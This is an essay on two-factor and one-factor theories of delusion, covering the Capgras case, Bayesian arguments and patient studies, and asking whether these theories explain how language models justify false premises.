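# Two-factor theories of delusion and the way language models justify false premises

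## Delusions, false premises and the proposed comparison

Two-factor theories of delusion, from psychology and philosophy, try to explain why some people hold bizarre beliefs against overwhelming evidence. They propose that an abnormal signal suggests a false idea, and a separate failure of belief evaluation then allows the idea to persist. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce false statements and support them with coherent reasons. This similarity raises the question of whether a theory developed for patients can predict how models come to justify false statements.

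Sullivan-Bissett's encyclopedia entry *Delusion* (2024) gives the example of Fred, who believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. If someone asked Fred how he can tell, he might answer that the impostor's eyes are a shade lighter and her hands a little larger, although nothing about his wife has changed. Suppose that a user asks a language model why glass flows slowly at room temperature and leaves old church windows thicker at the bottom. Glass does not measurably flow at room temperature, and old panes are uneven because of how glassmakers made them. A model that fails to correct the question may output an explanation that glass has no crystal structure (which is true), that it is really a very thick liquid, and that gravity has had centuries to work on it. In both examples, the reasons come after the false idea they support.

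### The main terms

A delusion is, roughly, a belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual also requires that the belief be false, that it rest on a faulty inference about the outside world, and that other members of the person's culture not ordinarily share it. Sullivan-Bissett collects objections to each part. Exempting shared beliefs excludes group delusions by definition. Some delusions can't be refuted in practice, so a clause about "obvious proof" adds little, and some researchers argue that patients can respond to evidence after all. A delusion can also be true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone with the delusion that a spouse is unfaithful may happen to be right, but the belief is still a delusion because it resists counterevidence. Some philosophers even deny that delusions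 are beliefs, a dispute that is also relevant to whether language models have beliefs.

Resistance to being challenged is the part of this definition that matters most for the comparison with machines. One wrong answer about glass is not enough to resemble a delusion, because the model would have to keep giving that answer when challenged.

Fred has Capgras delusion, the belief that a look-alike has replaced someone close. It is the standard example of a monothematic delusion, which concerns a single belief or a small set of related beliefs and can arise in an otherwise healthy person. A delusion is systematised when the person has elaborated it into a connected body of supporting beliefs. Sullivan-Bissett reports a strong link, with exceptions, in which delusions about many topics tend to be elaborated and those about one topic mostly are not. This complicates the comparison with language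 models, because elaboration is the behaviour of interest in models, but the two-factor theory was first proposed for monothematic delusions. *Delusions in the Two-Factor Theory* recounts how theorists later widened it.

Confabulation is a false account that someone gives without intent to deceive, often to explain their own belief or act. Fred's remarks about eyes and hands are confabulations that support a delusion, but confabulation and delusion can occur separately. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) distinguishes confabulation from amnesia, in which a person loses a memory and does not try to fill the gap, and from delusion, a false belief about the external world. The model's story about glass looks much like confabulation. It is much less clear whether anything in the model corresponds to the delusion behind Fred's story.

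A false premise, which linguists call a false presupposition, is an untrue statement that a question or request takes for granted. For example, "Why does glass flow?" falsely presupposes that glass flows. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, call model errors caused by false premises "suggestibility", after the memory distortion in which people absorb false details from someone else's suggestion.

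### How a language model produces text

Given some text, a language model calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The program picks one of the probable tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The text the model works from is called its context, and it includes the user's question, any instructions from the developer and everything the model has output so far in the conversation.

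The calculation uses the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Further training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that human or automated graders score highly. Any information the model has about glass is spread across many weights, not stored as a list of sentences that someone could look up. The weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model, but its activations change. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from the weights and the context, and they represent what it is processing at that moment. Researchers can read and change them.

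Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. Its tokens become part of the context like any others and so affect the answer, but the passage may not accurately describe how the model computed that answer.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a reply depends only on the weights, the context and the random draw, unless an experimenter intervenes inside the model. A false idea can therefore come from the user's words, an error that training left in the weights, or an experimenter's change to the activations. Once the model has begun a justification, every later token depends partly on that beginning. This alone would tend to make the rest of the justification consistent with it, whether or not that beginning is true.

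### Hallucination, confabulation and delusion as words for model errors

The usual word for a model's false output is "hallucination". Berberette and colleagues quote a 2018 definition of it as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Researchers later divided such errors into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor refutes. The word became widely known around 2022, when ChatGPT arrived.

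In people, a hallucination is a perceptual experience of something that isn't there. Hilarius Bookbinder, in *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, cites the psychologist William James, who called hallucination "a strictly sensational form of consciousness" and delusion "a false opinion about a matter of fact". By that standard the glass example contains no hallucination, since the model makes a false claim and defends it but has no false percept. Fred does not hallucinate either, because he sees a woman who looks just like his wife but is mistaken about who she is.

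Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because it does not suggest that a model perceives anything. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that the term carries less stigma and that healthy people confabulate too. They also tried to show that false output is more story-like than true output, using a classifier that scored texts for narrative quality from 0 to 1. In one dataset the gap was small, with ChatGPT's false replies averaging 0.655 and the true counterparts 0.638. Two other datasets gave wider gaps (0.620 against 0.518, and 0.658 against 0.561), but people wrote the original replies in the first of these and some of those in the second. More story-like replies also scored as more coherent, though the fit was extremely weak (pseudo R² of 0.004). These results are weak evidence that models have a special drive to tell coherent stories when they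 are wrong.

Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* prefers the term "bullshit" because nothing in next-token prediction checks whether the text is true. This is a fair account of the training task, but it does not establish what a trained model contains. Sui and colleagues cite 2023 work that treats confabulation as a mismatch between a model's output and an internal representation of truthfulness that researchers can detect. Where such a mismatch exists, the model contains information that counts against its own claim, so it becomes reasonable to ask whether some process of evaluation has failed. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) object to all three metaphors.

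AI researchers used the word "delusion" before the current debate, mostly with other meanings. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent choose its own observations, including a constant maximum reward. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes "auto-suggestive delusions", which arise when a program that has learned to predict skilled players starts choosing the moves itself. In a padlock game with a partly random code, such a program can treat its own guesses as if they came from a player who knew the code. The recent phrase "AI psychosis" refers to false beliefs that users develop in conversation with a chatbot. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) analyses these beliefs as delusions distributed across person and machine.

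### The comparison as a claim that could be false

The psychologist Brendan Maher developed the one-factor theory of delusion, in which intact reasoning elaborates a faulty signal. People often summarise the psychology of delusion this way, but the two-factor theory adds a second abnormality, a failure of belief evaluation, because its supporters think that intact reasoning would eventually reject the idea.

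If the two-factor theory applies to language models, a model produces and maintains a coherent justification of a falsehood when something introduces the falsehood and a separate process that would normally reject it fails. This claim is wrong if models have no such process, or if the process works normally when a model defends the falsehood. In a one-factor version, misleading input would be enough, and the model would justify the falsehood by continuing text as it ordinarily does.

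Sullivan-Bissett stresses that a factor is not just any cause of a delusion but an abnormality that helps to explain the delusion in particular. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett (2021) likewise distinguish one-factor from two-factor theories by the number of abnormalities they propose. For patients, the baseline for abnormality is other people or the patient before the illness. For a model, the baseline has to be chosen, and a reasonable choice is how the same model answers a direct question. If it correctly answers that glass does not flow, but explains why glass flows when a question assumes that it does, there is a lapse to explain. If it also gets the direct question wrong, the simplest explanation is that it has the wrong information.

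When a language model justifies a false premise, there is a possible explanation that does not apply to Fred's case. Published text contains many "why" questions, usually followed by reasons, and a model that has learned this pattern could supply reasons for a false premise without any evaluation having failed. Schulz and Scheuber regard extrapolation from training text as the most critical alternative to any psychiatric reading of a language model. An earlier study had found that GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it received trauma stories and fell after relaxation texts. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person who had read those texts would score, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4's scores could therefore reflect either an anxiety-like state or a likely continuation of the text, and the results of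 an experiment on false premises can be ambiguous in the same way.

### How far researchers have taken the comparison

Work on language models has so far borrowed mostly vocabulary from psychiatry. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, start from the psychiatric idea of a false belief held with extraordinary conviction. They count a wrong answer as a delusion when the model's measured confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in correct answers. They also study how well such errors resist correction, so their results are useful evidence on persistence, but their definition does not depend on where the wrong answer came from or whether a separate check failed. *M-CARE* (2026), a catalogue of behavioural "disorders" in AI models, uses "Persistent Delusion Under Feedback" for a model that ignores contrary signals from its environment, but expressly disclaims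 the psychiatric sense of "delusion". de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, look for shared computational principles, but for hallucinations and confabulations rather than delusions.

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues come closer in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024), because they borrow the two-stage structure. They work with planning agents, programs that choose actions by simulating future situations. A generator proposes situations to aim for, some of which are impossible. In one test game, the agent must collect a sword and a shield and can never drop either, yet after picking one up it may still plan a route through a situation in which it has neither. The researchers added an evaluator that learns how many steps each target takes to reach. For an impossible target, the estimate grows towards infinity, so the agent can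 reject it. Delusional plans became significantly rarer. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states explicitly that the generator and evaluator correspond to the belief formation and belief evaluation systems in the human brain.

This shows that a separate evaluator can stop a system from acting on bad proposals, though Zhao and colleagues note that an error-prone evaluator would be useless. It is weak support for the two-factor theory because the researchers used psychiatry as a source of design ideas and did not set out to test the theory. Their agents are not language models and produce only plans, so there are no justifications to examine.

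*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) does report such justifications. Models trained further on maladaptive choices generated consistent negative interpretations that fitted the choices, although the training included no feelings or inner monologue. Models with a paranoid pattern of behaviour gave paranoid readings of events, without the safety disclaimers that untrained models mixed in when prompted to act paranoid. The paper explains such language as the most efficient way to predict what a depressed agent would do. That is hard to tell apart from extrapolation, so the results do not clearly show a first factor that the models then produce reasons for.

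A direct test would derive different predictions from the two-factor theory and its rivals and then check them in a language model. Schulz and Scheuber looked for tests of this kind in an audit of 43 studies, most of which apply psychiatric terms to machines. Only three compared a named theory of a human condition with its rivals. Those three concerned depression, learned helplessness and the disorganised speech of psychosis. None was conclusive, and none concerned delusion. Two language models coded the studies, no human has checked the coding, and the audit covers the machine-learning literature incompletely. Still, there seems to be no published test of the two-factor theory on a language model, so the evidence has to come from experiments designed for other purposes.

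## How the one-factor and two-factor theories explain a delusion

People can reach a false belief by misinterpreting good data or by receiving bad data. Southard drew this distinction in 1912, and *Measles, Magic and Misidentifications* (2019) uses it to define the two-factor theory, in which a deluded person both receives bad data and misinterprets them. In Brendan Maher's one-factor theory, the person receives bad data but does not misinterpret them.

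### Maher's one-factor theory

Maher wrote in 1974 that a delusion is "a hypothesis designed to explain unusual perceptual phenomena". He was thinking mainly of delusions of reference, in which someone takes ordinary events to have a special meaning for them. Some of the patients he described traced their delusions to a crackling sound that kept coming from a wall, or to light through a window that seemed abnormally bright. Maher thought that patients look for explanations in the same way as other people, including scientists, and arrive at odd ones because their experiences are odd. *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton, 2009) traces the idea to William James, who in 1890 described many delusions as theories that patients invent to account for their bodily sensations.

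In 1984 Maher and Ross divided the process into five steps. The person notices something unexpected, feels puzzled, makes further observations, has an insight that seems to explain everything, and then confirms it. None of these steps is unique to patients. A bizarre conclusion doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad, because a valid inference from a false premise can produce a false conclusion, as McKay (2012) points out in *Delusional Inference*.

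Normal reasoning can still be poor. A one-factor theorist can accept that patients jump to conclusions and defend their own ideas, because healthy people do this too and only an abnormality counts as a factor. In *Unimpaired Abduction to Alien Abduction*, Sullivan-Bissett (2020) argues that one factor is enough to explain how people form and keep the belief that aliens have abducted them, and that the same explanation works for monothematic delusions. This is a minority position. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, which argues that one-factor theories should be the default, concedes that the two-factor approach is probably the current orthodoxy.

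### The two questions of the two-factor theory

The psychologist Max Coltheart and his collaborators ask two questions about any delusion. What brought the idea to the person's mind? Why did the person not reject it, when it is so implausible and there is so much evidence against it? They think Maher answered only the first question.

For Capgras delusion, their answer to the first question begins with the autonomic nervous system, which controls involuntary responses such as sweating. Seeing a familiar face normally produces a larger autonomic response than seeing a stranger's. Suppose Fred has a small stroke that disconnects his face recognition system from his autonomic nervous system but damages neither. He walks into the kitchen and sees a woman whose face he recognises as his wife's, but the usual response doesn't come. If the woman were a stranger who looked like his wife, he would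 expect the response to be missing.

The step from the missing response to the idea that the person is a stranger is an abductive inference, which means accepting the available hypothesis that best explains the data. Coltheart, Langdon and McKay, in *Delusional Belief*, take its form from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Someone observes a surprising fact that would be a matter of course if a certain proposition were true, and so has reason to suspect that the proposition is true.

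They call such an inference "legitimate" whenever the proposition, even an absurd one, would lead one to expect the fact if it were true. Fred's inference is legitimate in this sense, but inferring from the missing response that today is Tuesday would be a malfunction, because the day of the week has no bearing on how he responds to a face.

The same pattern can produce different delusions from different abnormalities. Someone whose autonomic system responds to nothing might infer "I am dead", which is the Cotard delusion. Someone whose system responds to every face as if it were familiar might infer that acquaintances are following them around in disguise, which is the Frégoli delusion. These two abnormalities are still conjectures. In the delusion of alien control, patients no longer sense their voluntary movements as voluntary, and they conclude that someone else is moving their arm. In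 each case the abnormality explains why the person has that particular delusion.

The lack of a normal response to familiar faces does not explain why deluded patients keep believing the idea. Some patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, also lack this response but have no delusion. Two-factor theorists conclude that deluded patients must have a second impairment, in the evaluation of beliefs.

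They have placed this impairment at different points. In *Delusional Belief*, abductive inference produces only candidates for belief, and the second factor lets the patient accept an implausible one. In *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, the patient has already accepted the idea, with reasonable grounds, and the second factor prevents him from giving it up. Only the second version preserves Maher's claim that the delusional belief begins as a normal response to abnormal data, and most of the objections below concern that version.

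### Why "abnormal data" and not "abnormal experience"

Maher usually wrote about "abnormal experiences". Coltheart and colleagues avoid the phrase because many people treat experiences as conscious by definition, and nobody is conscious of the activity of their autonomic nervous system. Fred cannot notice that his skin didn't produce a slight sweat. If Maher's theory required a delusion to start with a conscious experience, it would be wrong about Capgras delusion.

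On this account, Fred is unaware of the stroke, the missing response, the search for an explanation and the choice of the stranger hypothesis. The first relevant thing he is aware of is the belief "That isn't my wife." He then has strange conscious experiences, such as living with a stranger who pretends to be his wife, but these result from the delusion. The term "abnormal data" covers both unconscious signals and conscious ones, such as the crackling in the wall.

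If the data and the inference are both unconscious, patients cannot report them, so their own accounts of why they believe the delusion are weak evidence about how it arose. When Fred says that the impostor's eyes are too light, he is not reporting the data that led to his delusion. Researchers have to infer the first factor from physiological measurements and brain damage.

### Explaining an experience or endorsing it

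So far the delusion has been an explanation of something, but a person can also acquire a false belief by taking an experience at face value. Sullivan-Bissett illustrates the difference with a woman who believes she has a second head. On an endorsement account, she has an experience as of a second head, perhaps because she hallucinates seeing and hearing one, and she believes what she experiences. On an explanationist account, she experiences only various odd sights and sounds, and she comes up with the hypothesis of a second head to explain them.

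In the endorsement account, the experience already contains the complete false idea, so whatever produced the experience also produced the idea, and the person's only failure is not doubting it. In the explanationist account, the person, or some unconscious process, adds content that was not in the data. *Delusional Belief* allows for both. A patient with a delusion of alien control may literally experience an outside power moving her arm. If so, she needs no further inference to arrive at the belief, although unconscious inference may have helped to produce the experience.

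Endorsement is harder to apply to Capgras delusion, because a missing response doesn't present anyone as an impostor. The psychologists Ellis and Young, whom *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* quotes, thought that patients rationalise the abnormality by deciding that the person is an impostor, a dummy, a robot "or whatever extant technology may suggest". If one abnormality can lead to any of these ideas, part of the content must come from somewhere else. *Amending the revisionist model* classes the theory of Coltheart and colleagues as explanationist. It could hardly be an endorsement theory, because the signal it describes is unconscious and so the person has nothing to endorse.

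### The calculation that favours the impostor

Coltheart and colleagues use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of new data, to test whether Fred's inference is reasonable. Let S be the hypothesis that the woman is a stranger, W the hypothesis that she is his wife, and O the missing response. The prior P(S) is how probable the stranger hypothesis was before the data. The likelihood P(O | S) is how probable the missing response would be if she were a stranger, and the authors take it as a measure of how well S explains O. When Fred compares the two hypotheses, the theorem takes this form:

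P(S | O) / P(W | O) = [P(S) / P(W)] × [P(O | S) / P(O | W)]

In words, the odds after the data equal the odds before the data multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

The paper assigns a prior probability of 1/100 to the woman being a stranger and 99/100 to her being Fred's wife, so the odds start at 1 to 99. It puts the probability of a missing response at 999/1000 for a stranger and 1/1000 for his wife, a ratio of 999 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 999 to 99, or about 10 to 1 in favour of the stranger, which is a probability of about 0.91. The stranger hypothesis becomes more probable, despite its low prior, because it explains the data so much better. On this account, Fred has made no error of rationality up to this point.

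McKay notes that a hypothesis can make an observation very likely without explaining it. If Fred's wife were having an affair, she would very probably have two legs, but the affair would not explain her legs. This matters little when comparing two hypotheses, because she would be just as likely to have two legs if she were not having an affair, so the likelihoods cancel.

The prior is a much bigger problem. With these likelihoods, the stranger hypothesis ends up more probable only if its prior is above 1 in 1,000. Suppose Fred gives it a prior of one in a million, which still seems generous for the idea that a perfect double has replaced his wife. The odds after the missing response are then about 1 to 1,001, so even before anyone argues with him, he should go on believing that she is his wife.

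McKay makes a similar point about the prior of 1/100 that Coltheart and colleagues give to an impostor. A man who sees his wife once a day and holds that prior should expect more than three impostors a year. McKay tries a prior of 0.00027, about one impostor a decade, and the probability that the woman is a stranger, given the missing response, is then only 0.21. Coltheart and colleagues cite David Hume's argument that a witness's report should not convince anyone of a miracle, because the miracle is so improbable to begin with. McKay applies this argument to the impostor.

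McKay acknowledges one possible defence, that the missing response might be far more than 999 times as probable with a stranger as with Fred's wife. For a prior of one in a million, the ratio would have to be about ten million to produce odds of 10 to 1. A rational reasoner probably could not assign a ratio that high, because the response could also be missing due to a fault in Fred's brain, even if the woman is his wife. So P(O | W) can't be lower than the chance of such a fault. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, the ratio could not exceed 100,000, and with the same prior the odds would still be about 10 to 1 against an impostor. Fred's unconscious inference may take no account of brain damage, but then it is not clear that the inference is fully rational.

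### Evidence for the wife and the second factor

Even if the stranger hypothesis is more probable at first, Fred soon gets evidence against it. His friends and family recognise the woman, she wears a ring engraved with his wife's initials, and she knows things about his past that only his wife could know. Coltheart and colleagues call this evidence O*. It is much more probable if she is his wife than if she is a stranger, so it should lower the odds of the stranger hypothesis.

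They don't work this step out numerically, but in a related calculation they put the probability of O* at 1/100 if she is a stranger and 90/100 if she is his wife. O* therefore divides the odds that she is a stranger by 90. Those odds fall from about 10 to 1 to about 0.11 to 1, a probability of roughly 0.10, so Fred should accept that she is his wife.

In the same calculation, however, they suppose that by then he is 99 per cent sure that the woman is a stranger. From odds of 99 to 1, the evidence lowers the odds only to 1.1 to 1. It is still slightly more likely that she is a stranger, and a perfectly rational Fred would be close to undecided. A second body of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would lower the odds to about 0.01 to 1, enough to settle the matter. But several friends who all go by the woman's face do not provide independent evidence, because a perfect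 double would fool them all. Whether intact reasoning would eventually reject the idea therefore depends on how convinced the person was and how varied the later evidence is.

In a related calculation, they found that the probability Fred should give O* before it arrives is (99/100 × 1/100) + (1/100 × 90/100), or just under 2/100. Someone convinced that his wife is a stranger should be surprised when his friends say she is his wife, but he then has to take their testimony into account, however unlikely it seemed beforehand.

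Coltheart and colleagues locate the second factor in how patients treat new evidence. Bayes' theorem specifies how to revise a belief given accepted data, but not which observations to accept. They assume that people are normally entitled to trust their senses and the testimony of others. On this account, patients with ventromedial damage do so and drop the idea of an impostor. Patients with Capgras delusion disregard the new evidence or explain it away, so they never use it to revise their belief. Coltheart and colleagues compare these patients to scientists wedded to a theory, only far more extreme, and think that the rejection of evidence often takes the form of confabulation, like Fred's remarks about the impostor's eyes and hands.

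One objection is that someone who can't evaluate beliefs should become deluded about everything. Two-factor theorists reply that the ability is weakened but not destroyed. Even a weak system can deal with most odd thoughts, because they pass quickly, but Fred's response is missing every time he sees his wife. The theorists give a similar explanation for why some patients' delusions come and go. Relatives argue with the patient until he gives up the belief, and then they stop. He no longer hears the evidence against it, but the response is still missing, so the delusion returns.

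Gershman (2019) shows that resistance to evidence does not always require a second abnormality. A person can update rationally and still keep a central belief if they hold it strongly at first and readily add auxiliary hypotheses that make awkward observations probable. Fred might think that an impostor would naturally steal the ring and study his past. If this raised the probability of O* under the stranger hypothesis from 1/100 to 1/2, odds of 10 to 1 would fall only to about 5.6 to 1. He would have accepted all the evidence and rationally kept his belief. The calculation is fair only if, before he saw the ring, Fred would already have expected an impostor to do these things. Even so, a persistent belief with an elaborate defence does not by itself show that belief evaluation has failed.

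### McKay's objections and his alternative

McKay also objects to an implication of Coltheart and colleagues' account, that the patients with ventromedial damage too believed in an impostor for a while before dropping the idea. Coltheart and colleagues admit that they know of no evidence for this and call it a conjecture. McKay adds that the response is still missing when the family starts to argue, and that the wife hypothesis may not explain O and O* together any better than the stranger hypothesis does.

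The paper's own figures support him on that point. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives 999/90, so the combined evidence favours the stranger by about 11 to 1. The final odds favour the wife only because the prior odds of a stranger were 1 to 99. Patients without a delusion would therefore be relying on the implausibility of the idea all along, which makes it less likely that they ever ignored it.

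McKay also asks why the patient would believe friends after discounting the wife, who presumably protested from the beginning. *Delusions in the Two-Factor Theory* replies on behalf of Coltheart and colleagues that a good impostor would also insist on being the wife, so her protests are poor evidence, whereas friends and family are a more reliable source. This seems right, although it does not supply the missing evidence that these patients ever held the belief.

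His most serious objection is about timing. Before the stroke, Fred believed the woman was his wife, and the missing response was new evidence against that belief. If the second factor had already stopped him from revising beliefs on new evidence, he would have ignored the missing response and kept believing she was his wife. For the account to work, he must acquire the first factor, adopt the stranger hypothesis, and then acquire the second factor before anyone has time to talk him out of the hypothesis. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* restates the problem as why patients can assimilate the abnormal data but not the contradictory data that follow.

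McKay proposes instead that patients give new data too much weight, not too little as Coltheart and colleagues suggest. He builds on a 1997 proposal by Stone and Young that forming beliefs involves a balance between keeping existing beliefs and accommodating what one observes. Bayes' theorem is one way to balance the two. In McKay's theory, the second factor is a bias towards explanatory adequacy, which makes people favour whatever explains the data best and give too little weight to how plausible it was beforehand.

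He models the bias by moving every prior part of the way towards equality. With two hypotheses, the person uses this value in place of P(H):

P(H) − x × [P(H) − 1/2]

The person follows Bayes' theorem exactly when x is 0, and priors lose all influence as x approaches 1. With more than two hypotheses, the 1/2 is replaced by one divided by the number of hypotheses. McKay sets x at 0.02. This raises his prior from 0.00027 to about 0.0103, close to the 1/100 he had called unrealistic, and raises the probability of the stranger hypothesis after the missing response from 0.21 to 0.91.

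The same small bias also has a large effect when applied to other priors. With the likelihoods unchanged, the odds that the person is a stranger, after the missing response, are as follows.

| Prior probability of the stranger | Odds without the bias | Odds with x = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10.1 to 1 | 20.2 to 1 |
| 0.00027 | 0.27 to 1 | 10.4 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 to 1 | 10.1 to 1 |

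The bias reduces the difference the prior makes between the top and bottom rows from a factor of about ten thousand to a factor of two. With the bias, a one-in-a-million hypothesis does about as well as one that is hundreds of times more probable, if both explain the data equally well.

A bias towards new data removes all three difficulties. Patients with only the first factor never adopt the belief because the idea of an impostor remains too implausible. Patients with Capgras delusion adopt it because of the bias. It doesn't matter which abnormality came first, since this bias would not have stopped anyone from taking the missing response into account.

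The bias explains less well why the delusion lasts. Suppose Fred now gives a probability of 0.91 to the woman being a stranger, and his friends then vouch that she is his wife. If the same bias is still operating, the figures above bring the odds that she is a stranger down to about 0.1 to 1. Fred should recover, because a person who gives new data too much weight should be easy to persuade with new data. The belief would return if each meeting with his wife counted as new evidence that she is a stranger, but a permanent disconnection is only one piece of evidence, however often Fred experiences it. McKay's theory seems to need another reason why the abnormal data keep their influence and the testimony does not. Sullivan-Bissett reports another problem, which critics raised against Stone and Young's version. People with such a bias should be unusually easy to convince with visual illusions,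 and there is no evidence that deluded patients are.

The two theories also differ about when a delusion begins. *Delusions in the Two-Factor Theory* explains that for McKay both factors operate when the person adopts the belief, so it is a delusion from the start. For Coltheart and colleagues, the belief becomes a delusion only when the person keeps it despite the evidence against it.

### An eight-step model of belief formation

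Coltheart and Davies (2021), in *How unexpected observations lead to new beliefs*, describe belief formation in more detail, again following Peirce. Their model has eight steps:

1. The person observes something unexpected.
2. The person thinks of a hypothesis.
3. The person considers whether the hypothesis, if true, would explain the observation.
4. The person judges whether it is worth pursuing.
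5. The person works out what else the hypothesis predicts.
6. The person tests those predictions by experiment, by observation or against existing knowledge.
7. The person considers the hypothesis in the light of the results.
8. If it has survived, the person accepts it as a belief.

Coltheart and Davies placed the second factor at step seven when they applied the model to delusions. Fred's hypothesis predicts, for example, that the woman will not know what he said when he proposed. She does know, and Fred may hear and understand her answer, but he fails to reject the hypothesis.

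This is a narrower failure than a general inability to take in new evidence, and it partly answers McKay's objection about timing. The missing response enters at step one as something to explain, and the process that handles it there can be intact. But "She is my wife" also predicted that Fred would respond to her face, and he gave up that belief when the prediction failed. The model still doesn't explain why one failed prediction led him to look for a new hypothesis while another had no effect.

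The steps also distinguish two kinds of error, failing at step seven of the evaluation and skipping the evaluation. Peirce accepted that some hypotheses seem so illuminating that people go straight from step four to step eight. The last two steps in Maher and Ross's theory, an insight followed by its confirmation, could describe this jump. Healthy people presumably make it too, so skipping the evaluation would not by itself be a second abnormality.

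### Prediction-error and hybrid theories

A prediction error is a mismatch between what the brain expected and what happened, and it is a signal to learn. The two-factor theory already includes this idea. Coltheart (2015) recalls his earlier suggestion that people use an internal model of the world to predict what they will experience next. When a prediction fails, something in their beliefs must be wrong, and they change or add beliefs until the event fits. In Fred's case, the failed prediction is the expected response to his wife's face.

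Prediction-error theorists propose instead that the error signal itself is faulty. In Fred's case there is a real mismatch, since a response that used to occur has stopped. In their theory, the brain can produce an error signal when nothing needs explaining. Unimportant events then seem important, and the person forms a delusion to explain them. Most of these theorists also reject a sharp distinction between perceiving and believing, and think that one disturbance can affect both. McKay defends the distinction with a point from the philosopher Martin Davies. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. If perceptions and beliefs were the same kind of state, this persistent illusion would seem to count as a delusion.

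*Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* accepts the label "one-factor" for the prediction-error account but describes the conflict with two-factor theories as "more apparent than real", because the accounts belong to different levels of explanation. Two-factor theories describe what goes wrong in psychological terms, such as evidence and belief, while the prediction-error account describes signals in the brain. One kind of disturbance in those signals could appear as two separate problems at the psychological level.

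Attempts to combine the theories rely on precision, which is how reliable the brain takes a signal to be. In the simplest statistical case, the brain revises an estimate by a fraction of the error, equal to the precision of the new signal divided by the combined precision of the signal and the prior estimate. If the two are equally precise, the estimate moves halfway towards the new data, and if the brain treats the signal as nine times as precise, the estimate moves nine tenths of the way. A brain that overestimates the precision of new signals will therefore abandon well-founded expectations because of a signal it should have treated as noise.

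In Miyazono and McKay's (2019) hybrid theory, the physical basis of the first factor is an abnormal prediction error, and that of the second is an overestimate of the error's precision. McKay had earlier compared the first factor to a signal and the second to turning up its gain. He concluded that either factor alone might be enough if it made the data salient enough, though most two-factor theorists would resist this. A very strong signal would need no amplification, and a weak one could be enough if it were strongly amplified. The difference between one factor and two would then be partly a matter of degree.

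Other theorists doubt that gradual error correction can describe every delusion. Some patients report that the delusion came to them suddenly, as a self-evident insight that explained everything. Harding, Wolpe and colleagues use hybrid predictive coding in *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions*. This framework supplements the usual step-by-step correction with a fast, learned route from data to interpretation. It combines two kinds of inference, unlike Miyazono and McKay's theory, which combines two theories of delusion.

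Miyazono and McKay also mention another combination, which would keep Coltheart and colleagues' second factor. Once the patient adopts the delusion, its predictions keep failing, and each failure should produce an error signal. If the brain underestimates the precision of those signals, the patient will discount the evidence and keep the belief. The two combinations require opposite mistakes, overestimating the precision of the data that suggest the delusion and underestimating the precision of the data that contradict it. A patient could make both mistakes, but a uniform tendency to overestimate or underestimate precision would not produce both.

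## What studies of patients show about the two factors

Researchers predicted the missing response to familiar faces in Capgras delusion before they observed it. Some people with prosopagnosia, who cannot consciously recognise faces, still have a larger autonomic response to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. In 1990 Ellis and Young proposed that Capgras delusion is the mirror image of prosopagnosia: patients recognise a familiar face but lack the autonomic response to it. Researchers could test this by measuring skin conductance, which rises when the skin sweats slightly. *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion* (Nie, 2023) cites six studies that confirmed the prediction.

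### Skin conductance in Capgras patients

In 1997 Ellis, Young and two colleagues showed famous and unfamiliar faces to five patients with Capgras delusion, to healthy people, and to psychiatric patients whose delusions did not concern anyone's identity. As Coltheart and colleagues report in *Delusional Belief*, both comparison groups responded more strongly to the famous faces, but the Capgras patients did not. Since the psychiatric patients were deluded too, having a delusion does not by itself remove the stronger response to famous faces.

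The five patients could recognise every famous face in the experiment and did not have generally weak autonomic responses, so their face recognition and autonomic systems both worked. The researchers inferred that the connection between the two was broken.

Hirstein and Ramachandran obtained the same result in 1997, and Ellis and colleagues described another single case in 2000. Patients with Capgras delusion are not usually deluded about celebrities, so Brighetti and colleagues used the faces of family members in 2007. The response was missing for these faces too.

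All these researchers took their measurements after the delusion had begun, so the delusion might have caused the missing response rather than resulted from it. A man who is convinced that a woman is a stranger might respond to her as he would to a stranger. The results with famous faces count against this, because the patients knew who the celebrities were and still did not respond. The studies included too few patients to show how many people with Capgras delusion lack the response.

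### People with the abnormality but no delusion

The main evidence for a second factor is a group of patients with ventromedial damage who lack this response but have no delusion. Tranel, Damasio and Damasio described only four such patients in 1995. Coltheart and colleagues rely on a 2008 personal communication from Tranel for the claim that these patients still correctly identified their spouses and relatives.

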